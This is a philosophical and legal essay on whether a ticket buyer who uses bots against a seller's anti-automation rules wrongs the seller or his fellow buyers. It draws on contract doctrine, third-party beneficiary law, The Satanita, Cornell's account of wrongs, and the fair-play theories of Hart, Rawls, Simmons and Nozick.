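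Some sellers try to establish agreement by declaring it in their terms. The Olympic organisers' *2028 Games Ticketing Terms and Conditions* (LA28) treat anyone who buys, receives or uses a ticket as having "read, understood, signed, and agreed to be bound by" the terms. That declaration can't establish agreement by itself, because a person who has not agreed to the terms has not agreed to the declaration either.

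A CAPTCHA gives better notice than any such clause. Anyone who uses software to get past a test for people knows that the seller wants human buyers, even if he never opened the terms. That knowledge is enough for the hall's complaint about its property, though it isn't a promise to comply. If the man also clicked "I agree", the hall can complain that he broke a promise too.

### Why the contract seems to stop with the hall

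A promise normally gives a claim only to the person who receives it. The man made his promise to the hall, so the hall can insist on it, sue over it or release him from it. Lawyers call this privity of contract, and English courts once applied it strictly. In *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861), the fathers of a bride and groom promised each other that they would pay the groom money, and wrote into the agreement that he could sue for it. The bride's father died without paying, and the groom sued and lost because he had given nothing in return for the promise.

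Ticketmaster's contracts follow the same pattern. In the earlier terms, users agree that abusive use may harm the company through "impaired goodwill, lost sales, and increased expenses", but the terms do not mention fans who lose tickets. A user who requests more than 1,000 pages in a day owes 25 cents for each extra page. The owner of a program that requested 50,000 pages in a day would owe Ticketmaster $12,250. The man in the ticket case, who wanted one seat, might owe nothing under this clause.

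Proskauer's *Ticketmaster Reaches Settlement with Ticket Broker over Unauthorized Use of Automated Bots* (2019) reports that Ticketmaster settled the suit over the *Hamilton* tickets on favourable terms that July. It did not need the consent of anyone who had tried to buy those tickets by hand. The seller can also decide in advance which software to allow. Under its *General Terms of Use* for developers, Ticketmaster licenses outside programmers to connect to its systems, on terms that cover ticket purchases.

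### Objections to the hall's authority

The man may answer that he had no real choice. The hall wrote the terms, offered them to everyone unchanged, and knew that hardly anyone would read them. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn gave the classic reply in 1960. He argued that people who sign a standard form agree to the few points they bargained over and give blanket assent to the rest, as long as the rest is not unreasonable or indecent. A ban on bots easily meets that standard, because it applies to every buyer, places almost no burden on honest buyers, and would be welcome to most buyers.

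Other clauses in the same contract may be unenforceable. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce Ticketmaster's arbitration terms. TicketNews' *New Ticketmaster TCs Very Close to Line of Violating Arbitration Judgement* (2025) lists buyers' lack of bargaining power, secrecy and the breadth of the arbitrator's powers among the court's concerns, and finds all of them unchanged in the August 2025 terms. But refusing to enforce an unfair arbitration clause does not free customers to use bots. Unequal bargaining power gives a court reason to scrutinize the stronger party's terms, and the ban on bots withstands that scrutiny.

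The objection is stronger when the seller changes the rules later. In its earlier terms, Ticketmaster claimed the power to change them at any time with immediate effect. Someone who opened an account when there was no rule about software has not promised to obey one added afterward. Under Live Nation's *Standard Purchase Policy*, which covers Ticketmaster sales, changes now bind only users who agree to the updated terms. Even when a buyer has made no promise, a clear notice on the sale page would still support the complaint about property.

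The objection is also stronger when people need what is on sale. Nobody has to see a concert, whereas a person who needs a visa appointment cannot sensibly walk away from the only office that offers one, so her clicking to accept the terms is weak evidence that she accepted them freely. But the other applicants need appointments too, and the fact that her promise to the office is weak does not show that she may treat them as she likes.

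A different objection concerns the hall's motives. Suppose it bans software only because people who buy by hand see offers of parking and insurance on their way to the checkout. The rule then protects only the hall's extra sales, like a cinema's ban on outside food that is meant to sell more popcorn. Most people would think that a customer who smuggles in a sandwich does the cinema a very small wrong. The cinema is entitled to set that condition, and its selfish reason makes the breach less serious but does not excuse it.

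The hall loses its claim if the rule serves only to help it deceive buyers. Suppose the checkout pages exist to slip a pre-ticked insurance charge past tired buyers, and the rule's only purpose is to keep buyers on those pages. The hall has no right to deceive its customers, so it has no right that they stay where it can deceive them. Someone who gets round the rule therefore takes nothing the hall was entitled to.

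Even a rule that serves only the seller can affect who gets a ticket once somebody breaks it. Suppose everyone in a race for tickets has to sit through the same ten seconds of offers, and one buyer skips them, gaining ten seconds on everyone else. The rule is not an allocation rule, because much the same people would win if the hall scrapped the offers for everyone. But the person he overtakes loses her ticket because he broke the rule. She might say that he owed it to her not to skip ahead while she waited, though she would find it hard to say that he owed it to her to watch the offers.

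Disabled buyers have the best objection. A blind person can't solve a visual puzzle, and someone with limited use of her hands may run out of time on a page with a countdown. If the hall offers no usable alternative, it shuts them out for a reason that has nothing to do with bots. Many countries legally require businesses to make reasonable adjustments, but the moral case for doing so doesn't depend on the law. LA28 promises to comply with disability law and sets detailed rules for accessible seats, but its ban on automated ordering makes no exception for assistive software.

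A blind buyer who uses software to get past such a puzzle does not wrong the hall, because the hall should have let her through. That removes only the hall's claim about the puzzle, so she still has to respect the limit on tickets. If her software also moved her from 500th in line to the front, the hall could complain about that, since she would still have been 500th if the hall had let her through.

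None of these defenses applies to the man in the ticket case. He was able to buy by hand, he knew about the ban, and the ban protected more than the hall's parking sales. So the hall has a claim against him, though perhaps a modest one, because he paid full price and put little load on its servers. The other buyers can argue in three ways that his breach concerns them too.

### Buyers as third-party beneficiaries

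A widow can collect on her husband's life insurance even though she never signed the policy. American courts decide such cases largely by section 302 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. An outsider is an intended beneficiary, and can enforce the promise, if two conditions hold. First, giving her that right must be an appropriate way to carry out what the parties intended. Second, either performance of the promise would pay a debt that the promisee owes her, or the circumstances must show that the promisee means her to have the benefit. Anyone else who gains is an incidental beneficiary and cannot sue. RVCC's *Third-Party Rights*, a textbook chapter, describes an intended beneficiary as "part of the purpose for the contract in the first place".

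The hall owes the man's fellow buyers no debt, so they would have to show that it wanted his promise to benefit them. Ticketmaster has supplied some evidence for such an argument. In its complaint over the *Hamilton* tickets, Ticketmaster (2018) told the court that it tries to give all consumers "a fair opportunity to acquire the best available tickets" and that it bans bots for this reason. Its earlier terms also forbid users to "restrict or inhibit any other person from using the Site", and in its purchase policy it says that ticket limits "combat unfair ticket buying practices". In a more recent statement on ticketing reform, Live Nation describes its fight against bots as a way to protect artists and fans.

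A buyer could build a respectable case on these statements, but a seller may want to help its customers without giving them a right to sue one another. The California Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974, reproduced on SCOCAL). Several companies had taken government money to provide jobs for unemployed people in East Los Angeles, and residents sued because the jobs never came. The court held that the residents were only incidental beneficiaries, because the government meant the jobs to serve a public purpose rather than as gifts to them, and the contracts nowhere made the companies liable to people in their position.

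The contracts provided for those residents much more specifically than any ticket order provides for a fan. Ticketmaster may sincerely want fair sales, but they also keep its customers and the venues happy, and its complaint mentions "the demands of consumers and its own clients". Under the reasoning in *Martinez*, the fans' benefit looks like a means to those ends.

A Pennsylvania case is more encouraging for the buyers. According to Casebriefs' *Scarpitti v Weborg*, people who had bought plots in a housing development sued the architect the developer had hired to approve building plans. The court let them enforce his agreement with the developer, although the parties had never spelled out that right. The building restrictions existed to make the plots more attractive, so the plot owners were meant to benefit when the architect applied them properly. A fan could argue that a ban on bots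 likewise makes a sale more attractive to people like her.

But the restrictions were part of what the plot owners paid for when they bought their land, while the fans who most want to complain about the man have bought nothing. The plot owners also sued the person in charge of applying the rules, so a fan who followed their example would sue the hall or its queue operator rather than another customer.

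The wording of Ticketmaster's contracts makes the buyers' case even weaker. Live Nation defines the purchase policy as an agreement "between you, the user" and the company. Ticketmaster can cancel a rule-breaker's order, but it doesn't promise to offer the seats to whoever missed out. In its earlier terms it disclaims all liability for "any failure of another user" to follow the code of conduct. It also asks users to release it from claims connected with any they have against third parties. So it allows that one user might have a complaint against another, but it doesn't create one. Neither document has a clause about enforcement by outsiders.

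Core2Learn's law textbook *Third-Party Beneficiaries* explains that, under the *Restatement*, the parties to a contract can also usually change or cancel an outsider's benefit until she has sued, has relied on it to her detriment, or has agreed to it at a party's request. A fan might argue that she relied on the ban by buying by hand when she could have used software. That would be hard to prove for most fans, who would have bought by hand anyway.

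English law abandoned the strict rule of *Tweddle v Atkinson* with the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999. An outsider can now enforce a term if the contract expressly says she can. She can also enforce a term that purports to benefit her, unless the contract, properly read, shows that the parties did not intend her to. The contract must identify her by name, class or description, and "other customers in this sale" would be enough. This is more generous than the American test, because once a term purports to benefit her, the other side has to show that she was not meant to enforce it.

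Sellers can avoid the problem with one sentence in their terms. Net Lawman's *Website terms and conditions template*, written for UK ticket agencies, contracts out of the Act. A hall that used such terms could ban bots for its customers' benefit and still keep the right to enforce the ban to itself. A fellow buyer is therefore unlikely to succeed as a third-party beneficiary on either side of the Atlantic unless the seller has chosen to let her.

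### The yacht race on the Clyde

The yacht owners in *Clarke v Dunraven*, also known as *The Satanita*, did better. In 1894 Lord Dunraven and Mr Clarke entered their yachts in a regatta on the Firth of Clyde. Each dealt only with the Mudhook Yacht Club, which organised the race, and agreed to sail by the Yacht Racing Association's rules. Clarke's *Satanita* broke a rule and sank Dunraven's *Valkyrie II*, killing one of her crew.

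Clarke offered to pay the limited sum that a shipping statute then allowed for a collision. Dunraven wanted the full value of his yacht and relied on the racing rules. Those rules, quoted in Australian Contract Law's *Clarke v Dunraven*, said that a yacht that broke any of them would lose her prize, "and her owner shall be liable for all damages arising therefrom". In 1897 the House of Lords held that the competitors had made a contract with each other on those terms by entering the race, so Clarke had to pay in full.

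Wikiwand's *The Satanita* calls the case notable because it fits awkwardly with the usual account of contracts, in which one person makes an offer and another accepts it. Clarke never offered Dunraven anything. A fellow buyer can argue that she and the man with the software are in the same position as the yacht owners. They dealt only with the organiser, they accepted identical rules, and each knew that the others had to accept them too. She can argue that if sailors can become bound to one another by writing to a club secretary, buyers can too by ticking the same box.

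The wording of the racing rule gives the best answer. An offender lost the prize and also had to pay for the damage. Ticket sellers' terms include a penalty like the first, since LA28 and Ticketmaster can both cancel tickets bought in breach of their terms. But the terms don't require the offender to pay damages to other buyers. When a yacht breaks a racing rule, the damage usually falls on another yacht, so an owner's promise to pay for "all damages" makes little sense unless he owes the money to his competitors. Ticketmaster's charge of 25 cents a page, by contrast, can easily be understood as a debt to Ticketmaster.

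Ticketmaster writes contracts with more than two parties when it wants to. Its *Terms of Use* (2022) for accounts at the Intuit Dome, an arena near Los Angeles, form an agreement among the user, the arena and Ticketmaster, and rule out any implied agreement among those three. They do not mention agreements between users, and a court would hesitate to find thousands of implied contracts in terms that define so precisely who is bound to whom.

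Even in sport, competitors do not always bring their claims against each other. After the 1981 Champion Stakes, a drug test on the winning horse found traces of a banned steroid, but an enquiry decided that nobody had broken the rules. 5RB's *Singer v The Jockey Club* records that the runner-up's owner sued the Jockey Club for breach of contract. He did not sue the winner's owner in that case. 5RB's *R v Disciplinary Committee of the Jockey Club, ex parte Aga Khan* summarises a later dispute about a filly that the club had disqualified, in which the Court of Appeal found that the club's powers came from its contracts with the people who had agreed to its rules. A ticket sale in which each buyer has a separate contract with the hall looks more like these cases than like the regatta.

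Dunraven also needed the contract only to increase the amount he could recover, because Clarke would have owed him something for a careless collision even if there had been no race. A buyer who loses a ticket has no such claim and would need the contract to create one. A closer comparison would be a yacht that broke a rule, hit no one and beat its rival to the prize by two seconds. The court in *The Satanita* did not decide whether the rival could then recover the prize money.

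A hall could settle the matter by adding the part of the racing rule that its terms lack. It could ask each buyer to agree with every other buyer in the sale to give up any ticket obtained with software to the next person in line. The man would then have broken a promise to her as well as to the hall. Sellers have little reason to write such a clause, since it would draw them into quarrels among their customers. But they could write one, so a fellow buyer lacks a contractual claim because of how sellers draft their terms, not because of anything about scarce goods or queues.

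### Wronged by a promise to someone else

Nicolas Cornell would say that fellow buyers don't need a right under the seller's terms to be wronged when someone breaks them. In his article "Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties" (2015), he argues that breaking a promise can wrong a person who had no right under it. The idea goes back to his doctoral thesis, *Wrongs without Rights* (2014), where he asked how the obligations that others owe us relate to the complaints we can make.

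An example from H. L. A. Hart makes the idea plausible. A man promises his friend to look after the friend's elderly mother while the friend is away. Hart thought that the right belonged to the friend, who received the promise, and that the mother would merely benefit. Now suppose the man forgets, and the mother goes without food for two days. It would be strange if he apologised to his friend but not to her. On Cornell's view, the man could have wronged the mother even if Hart was correct that the right belonged to the friend.

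Cornell can explain this because he gives rights and wrongs different roles. Oberdiek (2025), in *Review Of "Wrongs And Rights Come Apart" By N. Cornell*, summarises the later book's view that rights concern future conduct, as promises do, while wrongs concern past conduct and call for correction. Before the sale, only the hall has the features of a right-holder listed in a Jotwell review of the book, such as the power to release the man from his duty. Once he has used his software, the question is who has a complaint about what happened, and that may be someone other than the hall.

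If the hall had given him permission beforehand, he would have broken no promise, and on this view his software would have wronged nobody. If the hall only forgives him afterwards, it gives up its own complaint, but the fellow buyers still have theirs. Cornell also thinks that a person's rights can be violated without her being wronged. A hall that sold every seat at full price might be an example. The fellow buyers would then be the only people wronged, although only the hall had a right.

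Many lawyers and philosophers reject the whole approach. Molina counts among Cornell's opponents the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the opinion in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway guards had pushed a passenger who was carrying fireworks. The package fell and exploded, and a set of scales some distance away toppled onto Helen Palsgraf. Cardozo said that she had to sue for a wrong personal to her, and not "as the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another". He might have said that the fellow buyers are likewise basing their complaint on a wrong done to the hall.

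Jonker (2023) formulates the principle that one person has a right that another do something if, and only if, the other wrongs her by inappropriately failing to do it. Someone who accepts this principle can answer Hart's example in two ways. They can say that the mother was wronged and so had a right after all, perhaps because she depended on the man once he had taken on her care. Or they can say that she had no right and so was not wronged, only very unlucky in her son's choice of friend. The second reply is hard to believe about a hungry old woman, but quite easy to believe about a fan who misses a concert.

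Cornell's account also makes the man's wrongs depend heavily on luck. If he jumped the line from 500th place, he took a ticket that would have gone to the 100th person, and she could say he wronged her. If he had arrived 40th, he would have pressed the same button without depriving anyone of a ticket. Cornell can accept this, since a drunk driver who hits a child has wronged someone whom a luckier drunk driver has not. But anyone who believes the man wronged everyone who obeyed the ban, whether or not they missed out, needs a different argument.

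The hardest objection to answer is still Hershovitz's, that Cornell's view makes it difficult to limit who counts as wronged. Suppose another buyer falsely tells his employer he is ill, stays home on the morning of the sale and buys the last ticket by hand. If he had gone to work, the next person in line would have got it. He breached a duty to his employer, and she lost her ticket as a result, yet hardly anyone would say he wronged her. If harming someone by breaching another person's right were enough to wrong her, her complaint would be as good as that of the woman who lost her ticket to a buyer using software.

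Cornell could reply that the breach has to be connected to the loss in the right way. The connection is easy to see in the ticket case, because the ban on software governs how people compete for seats, while the employer's rule about sick leave doesn't. But this reply again makes the fellow buyers' interests part of the reason for the rule. If the man wronged them because he broke a rule that was partly there to keep the sale fair to them, we are close to saying that he owed it to them to keep the rule. That conclusion would be supported by the fact that the other buyers were holding back from software under the same rule while he used it. The sick-leave case has no similar fact.

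## Other buyers as participants in a fair scheme

In 1955 H. L. A. Hart argued that people who follow the same rules can owe it to one another to keep following them. Philosophers now call this the principle of fair play. If it applies to ticket sales, the other buyers have a claim against a buyer who breaks the anti-bot rules, even though he promised them nothing and contract law gives them no claim.

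### Hart and Rawls on fair play

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes Hart's statement of the idea. When several people run a joint enterprise by rules and each gives up some freedom by obeying, those who have obeyed have a right that anyone who has benefited from their obedience obey in turn. Hart added that the rules may let officials enforce them, but that the moral duty to obey is still "due to the cooperating members of the society". If a ticket sale is an enterprise of this kind, the hall is the official, and the man owes his restraint to the people buying alongside him rather than to the hall.

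Hart did not think that this duty depends on consent. *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of class notes from Pomona College, contrasts it with a promise, which is consistent with everyone's equal right to be free because the promisor chose to give up some of his freedom. A duty of fair play needs no such choice, because it makes people's freedom equal again. When 999 people click by hand and one man uses whatever tools he likes, he has more freedom than they do, at their expense.

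The political philosopher John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964. He imagined a just scheme of cooperation that benefits everyone in it, but only if nearly everyone cooperates. Cooperating requires each person to give something up, if only some liberty, and a person could enjoy the benefits without doing his part. Rawls concluded that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do his part.

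### Arriving first and cutting in line

Hart and Rawls were mainly interested in whether citizens must obey the law. John and Millum (2020), in *First Come, First Served?*, apply the principle to queues.

They first ask whether arriving first gives a person a right to the good, and some cases suggest that it does. Suppose a shopper with a full cart needs five minutes at the checkout, and the woman behind her needs one. If the second woman goes first, their combined time there falls from eleven minutes to seven. Yet most people would be outraged if she simply stepped in front.

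John and Millum still deny that there is a general right to be served in order of arrival. John Locke's account of property comes closest to a theory of such a right. It holds that a person can acquire unowned land by working on it, if he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Nobody who takes a scarce good can meet that condition. Concert tickets also already belong to someone, and John and Millum accept that owners have some latitude in how they distribute what they own. People's feelings about queues also vary from place to place. In most of Britain, it is rude to board a bus ahead of someone who reached the stop first, while in many parts of the United States the first person to arrive would not expect to board first.

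Another of their cases resembles a ticket sale. The US government announces that it will distribute a scarce flu drug and appoints a commission to decide by the end of the week who should get it. Frightened people start queuing on the first day. John and Millum doubt that the queue obliges the government to serve them in order, or even to give their waiting any weight. Similarly, a fan who opens the hall's sale page at dawn gains no right to a ticket if the hall always meant to draw names at random.

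According to John and Millum, people in a queue have "a general right not to be set back by line cutting", as long as the system is sufficiently just. They derive this right from a principle of fair play with four conditions, which they apply to a queue at a ticket machine.

1. The queue is an active scheme of cooperation.
2. Everyone except the person at the front restricts their own liberty by standing in line instead of walking up to the machine.
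3. Over time the practice benefits them all, because the alternative is a mob around the machine.
4. Someone can free-ride on it. A man who slips in as the last user leaves does not have to fight through a crowd, because the others are standing in line, and they all wait longer because of him.

The people in line can therefore complain that someone who cuts in front is taking advantage of them. This explains why shoppers resent a queue-jumper but not someone who leaves sooner by using an express checkout, which the shop's rules allow.

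John and Millum add that a cutter who gains nothing still wrongs the others, and that this distinguishes the duty of fairness from a duty not to exploit people. Suppose the man's software gets him to the front, but the hall declines his card, and everyone behind him waits an extra thirty seconds. He gains nothing, but he still seems to have wronged them, if only slightly. The case is less clear if the hall blocks his software before it gets him a place in line. Nobody has waited any longer, so he has not violated anyone's right "not to be set back". But John and Millum also describe a duty to play by the system's rules, and he has broken that duty even though he delayed no one.

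### What online buyers give up

Someone at the back of a physical queue could walk to the front but chooses not to. Many people in an online sale have no such choice, because the waiting room holds them in place and they don't know any way to buy a ticket except by clicking by hand. So it sounds odd to say that they are restraining themselves.

Some of the other buyers certainly are participants in a fair scheme. Suppose 60 of the 999 know how to run the same kind of software and have decided not to. They can make exactly Hart's complaint. But it would be strange if only they could make it. Someone who cuts into a physical queue ahead of a frail man and a rugby player wrongs them both equally, even though the frail man could not have pushed past anybody.

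One explanation is that the frail man accepts the queue and waits his turn, and it doesn't matter what he would do if he were stronger. Hart's right belongs to those who have "submitted" to the rules, and a person can submit to a rule she has never been tempted to break. That is plausible, though it's a stretch to say she has given something up.

A better explanation is that sellers usually have other rules besides the ban on software. The hall may also limit people to one account and one ticket, and most people could find a way round at least one of those limits. In a random draw, someone who entered ten times would raise her chance from 10% to roughly 65%, but if everyone entered ten times, each would be back at 10%. So everyone who enters only once gives up a large advantage, even if she has never written code. Obeying the ban on automation may also become a bigger sacrifice for ordinary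 buyers as more of them have an AI agent they could send to the sale.

### What the others gain from it

When all buyers show restraint, they save the money they would have spent competing for the same number of tickets. Suppose the hall allowed software and every buyer spent $5 on the same program. Each would still have a one in ten chance of getting a ticket, and together they would have wasted $5,000. If they all obey a ban, they have the same chance and keep their money. Queuing at a ticket machine similarly spares people a fight that would not produce any more tickets.

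But some people are better than others at this kind of fight. Suppose that without the ban, 200 buyers would use software that beats anyone clicking by hand. Each of them would have a 50% chance of getting a ticket, and the other 800 buyers would have no chance. The ban helps those 800 but cuts the chances of the 200 from 50% to 10%. If the man is one of the 200, he can argue that he owes nobody anything for the scheme because it makes him worse off.

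A strong man at a ticket machine could make the same objection, since he would do well in a mob, yet hardly anyone thinks he may push to the front. John and Millum's remark that the benefits come over time is only a partial answer to this objection. The strong man will benefit from the queue when he is old, but a good programmer might do better without the ban for decades.

Still, the programmer objects to the hall's having a ban at all, and he broke the ban instead of campaigning against it. In the free-for-all he says he would prefer, he would have had a 50% chance of a ticket. By using software while the other 199 buyers obey the ban, he makes himself almost certain of one, so he gains from their restraint even compared with the system he prefers.

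He might also say that one program among 1,000 buyers does no harm to the sale. Rawls's version of the principle gives this defence some support, because it covers only benefits that depend on nearly everyone's cooperation. Simmons thinks Rawls should have left out that condition. In his example, a community bans evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure, although half the members could water their lawns then without affecting it. A member who breaks the ban still takes unfair advantage of the neighbours who keep to it. On this view, the fact that the man arrived 40th and would have got a ticket anyway would not excuse him.

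### Nozick's loudspeakers

Robert Nozick rejected the whole principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, which Simmons quotes, your neighbours find a public-address system and start a programme of entertainment. They assign each adult in the neighbourhood one day to play records, read the news and tell funny stories. After 138 days, during which you have sometimes opened your window and enjoyed listening, your turn comes. Nozick thinks you have no duty to take it, especially if you would rather do without the broadcasts than spend a day on them. He argues that people cannot just give you a benefit and then demand something in return.

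Defenders of fair play usually accept what Nozick says about the example but deny that it refutes them. Tosi (2015) explains in *The Possibility of a Fair Play Account of Legitimacy* that some of them reply that merely receiving a benefit is not enough, and that people must accept it willingly and knowingly or see themselves as participants in the scheme.

Simmons replies that a person has accepted a benefit if she tried to get it and succeeded, or if she took it willingly and knowingly. He calls music from loudspeakers an "open" benefit, since you can avoid it only by staying indoors with the windows shut. Other benefits are "readily available", meaning that people can easily do without them. His example is a well that the neighbours vote to dig after their tap water turns yellow. Jones votes against it, announces that he will have nothing to do with it and pays nothing, but he takes water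 home from the well every night. Simmons thinks that Jones has to do his part because he went out of his way to benefit from the scheme, even though he never consented to it.

John and Millum argue that neither of Nozick's worries applies to queues, because anyone who wants the good has reason to see herself as taking part, and anyone who doesn't want the queue's benefits can stay out of it. Klosko, in *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits*, draws a related distinction between refusing a state's important benefits, most of which people receive even if they do not accept them, and refusing something the provider can withhold. A concert ticket is in the second category, since the seller can withhold it.

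The case of the man with the software looks a lot like Jones's. He got an almost empty path to the checkout from the other buyers and gave them nothing in return. He can object that Jones took water his neighbours had paid for, whereas he bought his ticket from the hall at full price. Those differences are real, but they concern the ticket, not the benefit he got from the other buyers.

He can also say that he had no real way to refuse the benefits of the other buyers' restraint, because only one seller had tickets for this concert and he could avoid benefiting only by staying away. For a concert, that seems fair to expect of him. Simmons's examples of benefits that people cannot reasonably escape, such as police patrols and the rule of law, are ones a person would have to move away to avoid, whereas this buyer would only have to miss a show. A visa appointment is different, because an applicant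 who stays out of the queue may have to give up a job or a family reunion. John and Millum's claim that anyone can refuse the benefits by not joining is much less convincing there.

Even so, an applicant who has to join a queue can usually wait her turn. She mostly just has to refrain from cutting in, whereas Nozick's neighbour has to give up a whole day to do his part. So she may have a duty not to cut in even if she had no choice about joining. If she does, the reason must be more than that she accepted a benefit, and the obvious candidate is that the other applicants' need is as great as hers.

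The man is much more like Jones than like Willie, another of Simmons's characters. Willie lives in a neighbourhood where everyone is supposed to spend part of the weekend gardening on shared land. He likes the tidy streets but would rather have ugly ones than do the work. Many people would call him a free rider, but Simmons disagrees, because Willie has not accepted the benefits in return for the work his neighbours ask of him. The man could likewise say that he would rather have no scheme at all than click by hand. But Willie only walks down his own street, whereas the man chose his method because other people were not using it.

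### A cooperative venture or a way of selling tickets

The hardest thing to show is that a ticket sale is a scheme of cooperation at all. The hall designed the sale and profits from it, and each buyer may think of herself as dealing only with the hall.

Simmons raises the same doubt about the state. He notes that citizens usually see its benefits as "purchased (with taxes) from a central authority" rather than received from one another. If they owe anything, they may feel that they owe it to the government and not to their fellow citizens. Ticket buyers have even more reason to think this way, since they really are buying something. Simmons also says that no cooperative scheme exists where there is "no consciousness of cooperation, no common plan or purpose". Strangers buying tickets online, each hoping that the others will be slower, do not seem to be cooperating in this sense.

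When someone rides a train without paying, the other passengers' fares keep it running. Yet most people would say that he has cheated the railway, and few would say that he has wronged the passenger next to him. Perhaps the man with the software has likewise cheated only the hall.

When a passenger doesn't pay, though, the railway loses the fare, and the other passengers lose nothing unless the railway later passes the cost on to them. In the ticket sale, the hall still gets its full price, and the buyers who obeyed the rules bear the loss. A railway also doesn't need passengers to restrain themselves for each other's benefit, whereas a hall with ten buyers for every seat can keep its sale orderly only if most buyers do so or it can force them to.

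The buyers' rivalry does not settle the question either. People who queue for the last loaves in a bakery are rivals, but they still cooperate on the order in which the baker serves them. It also matters little that the hall wrote the rules, since Hart allowed for officials and most queues are for something that someone else provides.

A more serious problem is that buyers may not know they are all refraining from using software if the only ban is in a clause deep in the hall's terms. But if the sale page announces the ban and the waiting room tells people that everyone gets one turn and one ticket, each buyer knows that she is doing her part and that others are doing theirs. The hall in the ticket case put its ban on the sale page, so the man can't easily say he thought his purchase involved only him and the seller.

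The requirement of mutual benefit also excludes some rules. When one buyer in a race skips the offers that everyone has to sit through, he gets ahead because the others are still watching. But the buyers are only putting up with the same nuisance, since none of them benefits from another's watching. Most people would say they don't owe it to one another to watch, though Hart's short statement, taken literally, would give the others a right that he watch too. An allocation rule is different because a buyer who obeys it gives the others a better chance, or at least a cheaper one.

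Go, in *Just Waiting* (2026), counts concert tickets among the goods for which queues matter morally, along with organ transplants and hospital appointments. He argues that queues help determine what people owe one another because they promote justice over time, uphold fairness, express people's equality and respect social norms. He also defends queues against the objections that they are unjust and that they add nothing to what need and justice already require.

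Go's reasons apply unevenly to online sales. Justice over time has little to do with a random draw, where arriving early gives no advantage. Fairness and equality seem to matter as much in a draw as in a queue. Social norms may be the weakest reason here. Britons grew up with bus stop queues and know what they mean, but many buyers have only recently encountered virtual waiting rooms, and some don't know whether the room is a queue or a lottery. A seller who wants buyers to feel that they owe each other something would do well to explain how the room works.

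### When many already cheat

The buyer may say he would gladly have clicked by hand if everyone else had. How much this excuses him depends on how many others are actually cheating.

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 buyers already use software that always beats a person, which leaves everyone else about a 5.3% chance of getting a ticket. If the man now uses software too, he takes one more ticket and lowers the chance for those who obeyed the rules to about 5.2%. Simmons thinks that a participant isn't justified in neglecting his duty just because a third or a half of the others neglect theirs. With 50 cheats, the sale still benefits honest buyers somewhat, so their cheating is a poor excuse for his.

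Now suppose 150 buyers use software. They take all 100 tickets, leaving no chance for anyone who clicks by hand. If the man joins them, he can only take a ticket from another cheat, and the cheats can hardly complain, because Hart's right belongs to people who have obeyed. He can also truthfully tell the honest buyers that they would have got nothing whatever he did. In Simmons's lawn example, the water pressure holds up despite a few cheats, but here the cheats have already taken away the honest buyers' chance of a ticket.

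Yet a buyer who uses a bot still gains from the honest buyers' obedience to the rule. With 151 programs competing for 100 tickets, his chance is about 66%. If the 849 people clicking by hand used the same software, his chance would be 10%. Hart's wording would therefore still give them a right to his obedience, since he benefits from theirs. Rawls's version would not, because the scheme no longer benefits everyone in it.

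Rawls's version seems better here. If the man obeyed, a cheat would get his ticket and the honest buyers would gain nothing. They may resent him for profiting from their good faith, perhaps justifiably, but it is hard to see why he should owe them a sacrifice that would only help people who had cheated them. They have a stronger complaint against the 150 who ruined the sale, and perhaps against the hall for running it so badly.

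This defence is easy to abuse. A buyer almost never knows how many others are using software, and anyone who wants to use it has a motive to believe that everybody does. If he thinks 150 people are cheating when only 50 are, his mistake may make him less blameworthy, but honest buyers still lose a ticket to him.

### Fast connections and free mornings

John and Millum claim only that people must respect the rules of a sufficiently just system. An online race for tickets favours people with fast connections and free mornings, so someone could argue that it is not sufficiently just to bind anyone.

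They argue that a method of allocation gives equally deserving people a fair chance if the organiser has no reason to think any of them more likely to win and if the result doesn't depend on people's fixed characteristics. In one of their examples, the first people out of a meeting get tea first, which is fair as long as the organiser doesn't know who will be sitting near the door. Serving people in alphabetical order may look just as fair on one occasion, but if the organiser keeps doing it, Andrea will always be served before Bathsheba.

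Many philosophers think that fairness requires a lottery. John and Millum reply that a queue can in principle give people chances as equal as a coin toss can, because both are ordinary physical events whose results nobody can predict. Critics such as Norman Daniels object that in practice first come, first served favours richer and better educated people. John and Millum accept that this is sometimes true, but answer that organisers can often correct it, for example by letting people with mobility problems skip a physical line. They add that rich people can exploit lotteries too. Very wealthy patients in the United States can join transplant waiting lists in several places to improve their chances of a match.

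By these standards, a pure race for concert tickets does rather badly. The hall's managers know that people with better internet connections tend to win, and the same people may win every time. A random draw among everyone who enters within a generous period does better, though it still excludes anyone who could not get online at all.

John and Millum do not say how unjust a system has to be before people may ignore its rules. According to *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play* (2018), Rawls's later version of fair play requires only that an institution be "reasonably just and fair". A race for concert tickets probably passes that test. It isn't a good way to treat people with slow internet, but their disadvantage is modest and they can live without the concert. The man's software doesn't help them, because it adds another advantage that most of them lack.

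Simmons goes further and rejects the requirement that the whole scheme be just. He suggests that each person should bear burdens in proportion to the benefits the scheme gives her, so someone it treats badly owes the others less, but perhaps still something.

Suppose the sale opens while a nurse is at work and cannot use her phone. The hall has given her almost no chance of a ticket, so on Simmons's view she owes the other buyers very little. But Simmons admits that his idea has limits where people cannot bear unequal burdens, and this is such a case, because she must either obey the ban on software or break it. Her excuse is strongest if her program only enters her in a random draw that she would have entered herself on a day off. If it takes her to the front of the queue, it may push out another nurse who swapped shifts to be at her computer. Even in the draw, her colleagues on the ward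 who didn't use software have the same excuse and got no benefit from it.

The man in the ticket case has no such excuse, because he was free that morning and could have taken his chance with everyone else.

### One wronged buyer or 999

In John and Millum's queue at the ticket machine, the man who cuts in at the front makes everyone else wait longer, so they all have the same complaint. But in the hall's sale, the man who breaks the anti-bot rules may deprive one person of a ticket, or nobody.

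If the other buyers have only a right not to be set back, their claims depend on where the rule-breaking buyer started. If he jumps from 500th place to the front of a line, he wrongs the 499 people he passes but none of the 500 who were already behind him. If he had arrived 40th, he would wrong only 39 people, and only slightly.

Under Hart's principle, by contrast, the right belongs to everyone whose obedience benefited the man. A woman who was 800th in line didn't lose her place because of him, but he got to the front partly because she and the others didn't use software. On this view, he wrongs every buyer who followed the rules, regardless of their place in line or where he started.

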